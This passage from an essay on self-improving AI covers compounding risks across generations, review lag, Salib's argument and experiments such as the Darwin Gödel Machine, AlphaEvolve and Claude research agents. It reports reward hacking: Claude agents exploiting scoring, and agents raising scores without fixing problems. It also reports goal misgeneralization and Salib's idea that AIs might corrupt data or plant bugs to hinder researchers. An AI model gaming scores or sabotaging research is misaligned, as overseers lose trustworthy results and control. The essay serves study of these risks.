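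The obstacle rules out one kind of trust, complete certainty derived from the agent's own axioms. It doesn't show that the child will do anything wrong. People can study both parent and child from outside, using stronger axioms than either has, and an agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof doesn't meet the obstacle in this form. But the obstacle does show that even a machine that wrote its child's code faces the problem that Vinge's principle poses for people, because it has to judge actions it can't foresee.

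### From proofs to tests

Practical systems run into other problems with proof before they reach the Löbian obstacle. Nobody can write axioms that accurately describe the internet or a company's customers, and it is mostly infeasible to prove anything useful about the behaviour of a network with billions of weights. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems now rely on statistical estimates and tests instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, evaluates its edits by their scores on coding problems.

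In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, report that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it can go on improving itself. An agent with a mediocre score may have better descendants than one with a high score, so their system estimates an agent's promise from the whole branch of agents that descend from it.

Tests also miss rare faults. A version that misbehaves in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 randomly chosen tests. That risk may be acceptable for one product, but a self-modifying system repeats it with every new version.

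### How small risks add up over generations

Suppose each generation has a 0.99 probability of keeping some property, such as stopping when told to, and a lost property never returns. If the generations are independent, the property survives two of them with probability 0.99², or about 0.98. It survives 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and 69 with probability of about 0.5.

Real generations would probably not be independent, because successive versions share code, data and methods. In the extreme case, one project in a hundred has a flawed method that destroys the property immediately, and the other 99 have a method that never does. The property's chance of survival is then 0.99 after both one generation and 50. In a milder case, half the projects run no risk and the other half run a 2% risk in each generation. The average risk in the first generation is still 1%, but the chance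 of surviving 50 generations is about 0.68, compared with 0.61 if generations were independent. Shared causes of failure therefore raise the average chance of survival, although a flaw in a widely used method would affect many systems at once.

The risk could also grow, for instance because more capable versions are harder to test. If it starts at 1% and each generation's risk is 5% larger than the one before (1%, 1.05%, 1.10% and so on), it reaches about 11% by the 50th generation. The chance that the property survives all 50 generations is about 0.12.

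Checks between generations can greatly reduce the risk. If developers detect nine out of ten losses and go back to the previous version each time, the risk per generation falls to about 0.1% and the chance of surviving 50 generations rises to about 0.95. If the check cannot detect half of all losses and catches nine-tenths of the rest, the chance is about 0.76. Such gaps are likely if an earlier version of the same system does the checking, because it may share the fault it is supposed to find. Developers should also compare each version with the original, since a series of changes too small to notice can add up to a large one.

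The process is still partly predictable. Someone who knew that the risk was 1% per generation could forecast that about 605 of 1,000 independent lineages would keep the property for 50 generations, give or take 15. For a single lineage, she could give only the odds. The more serious problem is that the 1% is invented, and developers would need to know the real figure for a system that keeps changing.

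### Wiener's argument from speed, and Samuel's reply

Wiener warned in 1960 that understanding might come too late, mainly because of speed. People and learning machines, he wrote, operate on "two distinct time scales". He gave the example of a driver whose brakes are no help because he notices a wall only after hitting it. He also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no feedback from them about his position. An off switch is equally useless to an operator who realizes too late that he should have pressed it.

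He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People therefore still need to predict what a fast machine will do, but they have to do it earlier and with less information.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He held that any intentions a machine appears to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reported his position in more detail. Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and design more powerful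 machines. But he insisted that people would first have to show the machines how, which would take still greater human understanding, so people would remain dominant.

Samuel's own program is evidence against him on this point, since he reported that it learned to play better than he did. He had shown the program how to learn, but he could not have shown it how to play that well. A passage in a 1977 anthology from the magazine Creative Computing makes the general point that a programmer who writes rules for learning doesn't thereby understand what those rules will lead to after millions of operations.

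Samuel also conceded most of Wiener's premise about speed. According to Burck, he said the program beat him because it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He mainly replied that machines have no will of their own, but Wiener's argument doesn't need them to have one, since the bottle factory bankrupts its owner without one. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was reasonable for the computers of the previous twenty years, few of which learned from experience.

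Samuel's side of the argument has some merit, because a fast machine can still be predictable. An airbag inflates before a driver can react, and people trust it because engineers tested the design in advance. Those tests are useful because the airbag in the car has the same design as the ones the engineers tested. When a machine acts quickly and also changes itself, earlier tests go out of date, and people may have no time to run new ones.

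### When changes arrive faster than reviews

Suppose a system makes 100 changes to itself every day, each of which takes effect immediately, and its developers can review 40 a day. After 30 days they have reviewed 1,200 of the 3,000 changes. That takes them up to day 12, so their detailed knowledge of the system is 18 days out of date. By day 100 they have reached the changes from day 40, and their knowledge is 60 days out of date, even though they are reviewing as fast as before. With twice as many reviewers, they would have reached day 80 by then, so they would still be falling behind, but more slowly.

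The developers could instead require every change to wait for approval. They would then understand the version that is running, but the system would adopt only 40 changes a day while the queue of proposals grew by 60. In this example, whether the system changes faster than the developers can understand it depends on how they choose to run it. Commercial pressure favours the less cautious choice, because a competitor that doesn't wait for approval could get ahead.

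Developers could reduce the amount of human review needed. If only 30 of the 100 daily changes could affect anything important, they could read those 30 and skip the rest. They would need a reliable way to sort the changes, which may be difficult because an important change can be a small edit. Changing the step size from 0.05 to 0.3, for example, meant editing one number. The developers could also have another AI system review the changes. That would solve the problem of speed, but if the reviewer misses the same kinds of problems as the system it reviews, its approval is weak evidence that a change is safe.

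### Whether self-training runs down

The discussion so far has assumed that a system can keep improving itself. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that one popular approach, training each model on the previous model's output, does not by itself lead to improvement.

Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to its possible outputs, and let R be its successor's probabilities. When the successor trains on the old model's output, its expected error is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The term H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor's probabilities differ from the old model's. It is zero only if they are identical, so the best possible successor by this measure is an exact copy of the old model.

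In practice the result may be worse than a copy, because the successor learns from a finite sample, which may omit rare outputs. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn outputs differ. If each generation adopts the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the previous one, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each time, as in the drift example. With samples of 100, about 61% of the diversity remains after 50 generations. Eventually only one output survives. We can predict this decline quite well, but chance determines which output survives.

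Fresh data from outside can prevent this, even if its share of each update shrinks towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too quickly. In a simplified model that ignores sampling error, suppose outside data make up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter, and so on. After 99 updates, only a hundredth of the original error remains, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

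The objection applies only when nothing independent of the model checks its output. It doesn't apply to a chess program that learns from its own games, because the rules of chess determine who won. It also doesn't apply to systems that run their proofs through a proof checker, or to systems that make programs faster and measure the running time. Most existing self-modifying agents use outside tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that language models that only criticise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds.

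The rest of the objection concerns open-ended improvement, in which the tests themselves have to improve. Zenil and colleagues see this as the difficult case, because a system that writes its own tests may become more self-consistent without becoming more competent. Independent tests protect against this, and they also give people a basis for predicting the system. This is some reason to expect that people will still be able to predict something about the systems that improve most reliably.

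### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Self-improvement could also work and still fade out. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes when this would happen using a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, R = χ*a*/σ. Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, approval and the rest of the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

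In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R is 0.75. As AI systems improve, more of their work survives the development process and R rises to about 1.06. But progress also gets harder, so R falls back below 1 well before the systems reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means broad competence across a chosen set of important tasks. The self-amplifying phase is brief and mild, although the progress made during it is permanent.

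Progress can be fast even when R is below 1. Burtsev's baseline, which has no feedback, reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. Weak feedback that never brings R above 1 still brings superintelligence about 22 years earlier. With very strong feedback, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *a* or how χ and σ change, and Burtsev picked values to show different kinds of behaviour. The model also assumes a fixed limit to what the current approach to AI can achieve, which a scientific breakthrough could raise.

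In the model, more money and researchers can make progress faster without changing R, so rapid progress is not evidence of an explosion. Forecasters who measure companies one at a time can also be misled, because the companies learn from each other. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 by itself and gains a further 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has an R of 1.1. The development cycle also limits how fast a self-amplifying gain can grow, however much effort goes into research. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead would take at least ten months to double.

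The "it will fizzle" objection to the argument from unpredictability is therefore weaker than it sounds. The developers in the review example fell behind a system that made the same number of changes every day. People can lose track of a system without an intelligence explosion if it changes faster than they can study it. In Burtsev's model, human review may also limit χ. If every change has to wait for a person, slow reviews hold back the feedback, and skipping them to speed up progress removes that limit.

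### Whether an AI would hold back

The law professor Peter Salib raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a capable AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. He says that words like "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

In one of his examples, people train an AI to make paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It then uses the same reward to train a better version of itself, which discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The new version is an improvement by the original reward but a disaster for the older system, because the two will now compete for metal. The older system could not have prevented this by copying its own goal into the successor, since that goal is spread illegibly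 across its weights, which it understands no better than people do.

Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can do it but only a few can advance AI research. He thinks alignment is hardest, because nobody has managed it. If so, there would be a period in which AI systems could improve themselves but would choose not to. Salib predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which would give people time to solve alignment first.

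The argument depends on alignment being about as difficult for an AI as for people. An AI that found it easier, perhaps because it could study its own weights in more detail, would have little reason to delay improving itself. The system must also care enough about its present goals to protect them. Different systems must be able to cooperate too, or each might improve itself for fear that the others would. Salib suggests that they could cooperate by showing each other their code. He also suggests that AI systems might hinder human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs, so the result might not be safe even if he is right about the systems' motives.

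The biggest limitation of Salib's argument is that it covers only systems that decide for themselves whether to self-improve. He sets aside AI tools that people use to build better AI and that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. A company can use such a tool to design its next model whether or not the tool would have reason to object.

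## Experiments in which programs design learning systems

Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments in which a program designs a circuit, a neural network or a learning algorithm. These experiments are a good test of the first premise of the argument for unpredictability, that learning systems already improve themselves in ways their designers can't foresee. In each experiment, people chose the range of possible designs, the evaluator and the budget, so we can compare what people chose with what the program found.

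### An evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a program evolve an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip as a grid of small cells. Software can change what each cell computes and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson gave the program a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, whose settings fit into 1,800 bits. The circuit had to put out 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

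The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering earlier strings, using high scorers more often. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

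Thompson also had to revise how circuits were scored. In earlier experiments he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and the search failed, apparently because small improvements did not raise the score. The new score at first slightly rewarded useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output, and the search got stuck on them until he recalibrated the score.

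The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells, and Thompson thought a human designer would have needed considerably more. He found the 32 by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether the circuit still worked. A few of these cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. A logic gate on such a chip is a group of transistors, and the evolved circuit relied on electrical effects that digital designers avoid.

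Later tests suggested that the unconnected cells changed the delays on nearby signals. Engineers could explain how most of the circuit produced a steady output, but not which physical effect registered the length of a wave. Even without a full explanation, they could predict that the circuit was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation, because they found that every wave reset it to a known state.

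Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the chip had gone through during the run, and made brief errors when he tested it hotter and colder. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes it as working only at the temperature of the laboratory, a narrower range than Thompson measured. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Someone who knew the conditions during the run could have predicted roughly where the circuit would fail without knowing how it worked.

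### Searching for networks and learning algorithms

Thompson's circuit did not learn, but neural architecture search, which became popular in the 2010s, looks for designs that do. In the best-known early example, from 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to write descriptions of others. Their program built each network from its description, trained it on small photographs, and tested it on photographs not used in training. Accuracy on that test was the reward for the network that wrote the description. After thousands of attempts on hundreds of processors, the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar kind.

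A search like this can surprise people only in limited ways. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the building blocks are usually layers that experts have already designed, and cites comparisons in which advanced search methods were often only slightly better than picking designs at random from the same space. Much of the designs' quality therefore came from the people who chose the space. They could not predict which design would win, but they could be fairly sure that it would be a conventional network.

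Real and colleagues removed most of that help. Their search built whole learning algorithms from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. They left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning. Each algorithm had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. They scored each algorithm mainly on how accurately it sorted small images into two classes.

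The search started with empty programs. It repeatedly picked about ten programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Real and colleagues estimate that as few as one in 10¹² programs in this space may solve even a trivial task. Each processor core could test up to 10,000 programs a second, and a typical experiment used between 100 and 1,000 cores for five days. At most, that is about four trillion programs, so random guessing would have found around four that solved the trivial task. The evolutionary search did much better because it could build on partial successes.

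From these beginnings, the search produced a two-layer neural network that learned by following gradients. Further searches beat a simple network of this kind by adding techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time. The techniques also suited the task. When training examples were scarce, the search found something like dropout, in which random disruption during training keeps a network from memorising its examples. When learning had to be fast, it found a step size that shrinks over time. People can read these algorithms because they are short programs. The algorithms did not improve the search that found them, since Real and colleagues were looking for algorithms for ordinary learning tasks, not programs that improve themselves.

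A later automated search at Google produced Lion, an optimizer published in 2023. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, combines that average with the newest gradient, and uses only the sign of the result to decide which way to move each weight. An engineer can read the rule in a minute but needs experiments to find out how well it works.

### Learning rules stored in a network

The result of a search is harder to read when it consists of weights. A learned optimizer is a neural network that receives a gradient and outputs a change to a weight, replacing a formula that a person would otherwise write. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained such optimizers on four small tasks. The largest task was to tune 82,250 weights in a network that recognised handwritten digits. The researchers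 compared each learned optimizer with three standard ones, using the best of 2,500 settings for each standard optimizer on each task.

The learned optimizers won on all four tasks. The evaluator was the average error over a whole training run, so it rewarded fast early progress. On one task, fitting linear equations, a standard optimizer kept reducing the error late in training, after the learned one had lost its advantage. Someone who cared only about the final error might have preferred the standard optimizer.

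Maheswaranathan and colleagues then tried to find out how the learned optimizers worked. They looked for momentum, a technique in which an optimizer's earlier steps influence its current one. In its simplest form, the optimizer keeps a number *v* and replaces it at every step with β*v* + *g*, where *g* is the new gradient. If β is 0.9, about 35% of a gradient's influence remains ten steps later. They also looked for gradient clipping, which limits the effect of unusually large gradients.

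The researchers plotted the change an optimizer makes against the gradient it receives. For plain gradient descent the plot is a straight line. Momentum moves the line up or down, and clipping flattens its ends. The learned optimizers showed both effects. Their internal states also settled towards a resting point, and simple linear equations described them well near it. The researchers could calculate the rates at which a disturbance near that point faded, and these rates did the same job as momentum's β. In some learned optimizers the main rate exactly matched the best β that people had found by tuning, and those optimizers performed just like ordinary momentum. Others also shrank their steps over time or adjusted them in new ways.

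Nobody had written these mechanisms into the networks, but researchers could identify many of them afterwards, which is some evidence that a design nobody foresaw can still be understood. The evidence comes from very small tasks, however, and larger learned optimizers have not always performed as claimed. Google trained one called VeLO on thousands of tasks, using more than 4,000 months of processor time, and presented it as needing no tuning. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk et al., 2023) tested VeLO independently and found that it did need tuning for particular problems and reduced training error no faster than its competitors.

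*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) describes a more successful learned rule, this one for reinforcement learning. Most hand-designed rules make an agent more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than its value estimates. Oh and colleagues had the agent make additional predictions whose meaning they did not specify in advance. A second network, the meta-network, took the agent's recent actions, rewards and outputs as input and produced a target for each output, including the policy. The agent then adjusted its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network served as the learning rule because it determined what the agent learned from its experience.

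Oh and colleagues trained the meta-network with gradients, as in ordinary training, but adjusted it to increase the rewards earned by the agents that learned from it. They chose the games and the form of the predictions, used reward as the evaluator, and estimated the gradients with an existing method designed by humans.

They first discovered a rule by training agents on 57 Atari video games. Agents that used it reached a typical score of about 13.9 on those games, higher than with any published rule, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also beat established ones on a separate set of games, which is more impressive because those games had played no part in its discovery. A rule discovered from 103 games and other environments did better still on unfamiliar tasks, so searching with a wider range of tests seems to help.

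Oh and colleagues studied the meta-network by observing its behaviour, and found that the unnamed predictions often changed sharply just before a large reward or a change in the agent's policy. The rule also used predictions about later situations to set targets for earlier ones, as many human-designed rules do. Its designers could therefore describe part of what it did in familiar terms. The rule made agents better at learning to play games, but it did not discover the next rule.

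### Programs that improve their own tools

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, contributed slightly to its own development. People give it a program and a way to score that program. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose edits, a computer runs and scores the edited programs, and the best ones go into the next prompts as examples. In one project, the program determined how to divide large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini into blocks that suit Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's version made these multiplications 23% faster on average than the version its engineers had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

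These two figures also give a rough limit on how much more there is to gain from speeding up the multiplications. A job that runs 23% faster takes about 81% of its former time (1/1.23), a saving of 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the multiplications originally took up only about 5% of it. Even if another search made them instantaneous, training would take only about 4% less time than it does now. To keep speeding up training, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts it could usefully improve.

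AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which on average recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read the rule, correct it and predict what it would do. Engineers can therefore keep some predictability by requiring a search to produce results they can read, though in other cases this might reduce performance.

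Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, analyse the published results of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive.
2. That agent examines records of its own performance on coding problems, proposes a change to its own software and writes the new code.
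3. The system tests the new agent on coding problems.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, where a later round may pick it.

People set the tests, the starting tools, the rules of the archive and the number of rounds, which was 80. They left the weights of the underlying language model unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in software projects, the first agent solved 20% of the problems and the best later one solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run.

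The successful changes were ordinary improvements to a programmer's tools. For example, agents gained the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace an exact piece of text, and write several solutions and choose the best. A person can know what a change is for without knowing how much it will help. Two agents tried to make editing more precise, and one scored 23.3% while the other scored 40.5%.

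In one version of the experiment, a fixed agent wrote all the changes, and the improved agents only solved coding problems. The best result was 39%, compared with 50% when the improved agents also wrote the changes. Roughly 19 of the 30 points gained therefore did not require self-improvement in the strict sense, and the other 11 apparently came from having better coders write the changes. In another version, without the archive, the best agent reached only 23%, which fits the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lesson that mediocre agents can have good descendants.

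The improvements carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. But the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. The system's developers also reported that some agents raised their scores without fixing the problem the scores were supposed to measure. Li and colleagues published a smaller version of the experiment for others to run, but they did not repeat the original or include any results.

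The 50% figure was also soon surpassed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the maximum in two years. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language model, and a better model can evidently improve a coding agent more than 80 rounds of changes to the software around an older one.

Klainerman compares self-improving AI with attempts to make a living cell in the laboratory. Chemists have made progress on separate components, but they haven't got them to sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone may fail when other compounds are present. The comparison fits AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine quite well, because each improves some components of a system that people still have to keep running. It is less convincing as a prediction, because engineers can read, copy and test software far more easily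 than chemists can assemble a cell.

### AI agents as researchers

Anthropic has tested whether its Claude language models can do some AI research. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

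Anthropic warns that these multiples do not mean real training runs have become 52 times as fast. The possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from code that costs millions of dollars to run. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to what one such improvement can do for a large model. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all started with the same code. Within a year, the models went from slightly below the researcher's result to far above it, on a task where people had set the goal and the way to measure it.

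The other experiment gave the agents more freedom. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how a weaker model can train a stronger one when nobody supplies the correct answers. Researchers use it as a small-scale model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Success has a convenient measure, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

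The "best score" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, the strong model's best score is 80%, and a new method gets the strong model to 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on this problem with two small language models. The task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23.

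The comparison favored the agents, which had far more working time and could invent methods, while the two people tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers predicted. Even so, the researchers had expected many of the successful approaches to fail, although they had chosen the problem and written the test themselves.

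Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas afterwards, however, and report that understanding and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. One method trained the strong model first on the half of the examples about which the weak model was most confident, then on all the examples with smaller steps. It recovered 0.68 of the gap. Another kept the examples whose labels best matched the way the strong model already grouped similar texts, and recovered 0.75. Its steps use standard statistics, though Wen and colleagues call it "alien".

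Wen and colleagues also measured the length of the methods' code and had Claude rate its complexity. Both rose at first, then levelled off while the methods' scores continued to improve. This is a counterexample to the assumption that better designs must be harder to follow, although five days is a short time. Wen and colleagues expect that if people reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

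People also helped by giving the agents different directions to explore. Without this, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas, and the group improved more slowly. But in preliminary tests, agents did worse when detailed instructions made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could choose their own next step.

The agents' methods did not always work outside the original experiment. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, but here the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the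 larger model, so a better version might still work. But nobody would have predicted such a small effect from the original scores alone.

### How far to trust the score

Differences in evaluation explain much of the gap between AlphaEvolve's success and the weak-to-strong agents' disappointing result. Google wanted faster multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured their speed, so a gain on the test was almost the same as a gain in practice. The weak-to-strong agents worked with two small models and one kind of data, but the researchers wanted a method for supervising much more capable systems. A method could do very well on the test by relying on features of those models and data that are missing elsewhere.

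Even if a test has no flaws, its scores can also mislead because a search keeps the highest-scoring agents, which may have been lucky. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 40% of a certain kind of problem, and each takes its own random test of 200 problems. Luck will typically move a score about 3.5 points up or down, so the best of the 80 will score around 48%. Anyone who relied on that score would overestimate the agent's ability by 8 points. Luck couldn't account for a rise from 20% to 50% here, but it could easily make a small improvement look real. Developers can correct the estimate by retesting the chosen agent on problems that weren't used to select it. Wen and colleagues accordingly recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

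Some of these designs also work on tasks other than those used to develop them. The reinforcement-learning rule did well on unfamiliar games, and the SWE-bench agent did well on Polyglot. But the published record is probably too favourable, since researchers have less reason to write up a search that found nothing, so it is hard to say how often a gain on one test carries over to another.

AutoML-Zero, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the learned optimizers mostly found techniques that experts recognised, or combinations of them. Thompson's circuit was much stranger, and its search had the fewest restrictions, because it could use any physical effect on the chip that improved the score. Designers who limit a search to readable programs give up some solutions but have a better chance of understanding the result, though they still can't predict which program the search will find.

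More recent work applies automated research to aims that are harder to measure than speed. In a 2026 successor to the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. Such benchmarks test for faults like deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that improves on a deception benchmark may have become more honest in general, or it may have changed only in the situations the benchmark covers. People can't tell which from the score alone, and they need to know before they can predict how the model will behave in other situations.

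## Experiments in which training produces behaviour nobody specified

Every large language model comes from ordinary weight learning. Its trainers know what they are rewarding, but what the network learns from that reward can still surprise them, sometimes in harmless ways.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, just as 10 + 5 gives 3 on a 12-hour clock. Their network used the numbers from 0 to 112, so a total of 113 counted as 0. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, because it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call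 this kind of late jump "grokking".

A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turned the numbers into angles instead. On the 12-hour clock, its method would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and take the cosine and sine. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
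2. Combine them with the formulas cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The results are 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 90°. The answer 3 is at 90°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 are 30° away and score 0.87, while 9 scores −1.

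The right answer scores highest, but only by a small margin. A second set of angles, at 150° per hour, also gives the answer 3 a score of 1, but gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The real network used five rotation speeds like these.

Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing the five speeds from the network's calculations, which reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing everything else slightly improved its performance. They also found that the rotation method had been growing steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, so accuracy alone gave no warning of the later jump. The jump came when the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers.

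Other researchers have since found the same trigonometry in a network that produces images of numbers (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the explanation to choose design changes that should let a network skip the memorising phase, then tested whether the speed-up on addition also held for multiplication. The details remain harder to predict, because different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms, even on addition alone (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025).

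The surprise was confined to the method. Anyone could predict the trained network's answers, because they were the correct sums.

### The wrong aim and the wrong score

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and missed the coin.

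In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps a skill in a new situation but pursues an aim other than the one its trainers intended. In one experiment, trainers wanted an agent to get a coin, but running to the end earned the same reward in every training level. An observer could have listed both possible aims beforehand, but could not have determined from the training scores which one the agent had learned.

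Once researchers understood this, they could predict what would help. The more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that pursued the coin even though it had always been at the end during training. This agent kept learning in the new levels, but received no information about reward there.

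People had rewarded the right thing in CoinRun, but sometimes the reward itself leaves a loophole that lets a system score well in a way its designers did not intend. This is called reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average about 20% higher than human players. Nobody had thought of the lagoon, though anyone who had compared the points available there with those along the course could have predicted this behaviour.

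More capable systems can search for loopholes in more places. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which making a model as little as 30% larger was enough for reward hacking to appear. Language models also hack rewards, as the Claude agents did in the weak-to-strong experiment. People can therefore predict that a capable system will probably exploit a flawed score, but they can't predict how it will do so.

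### Insecure code and hostile answers

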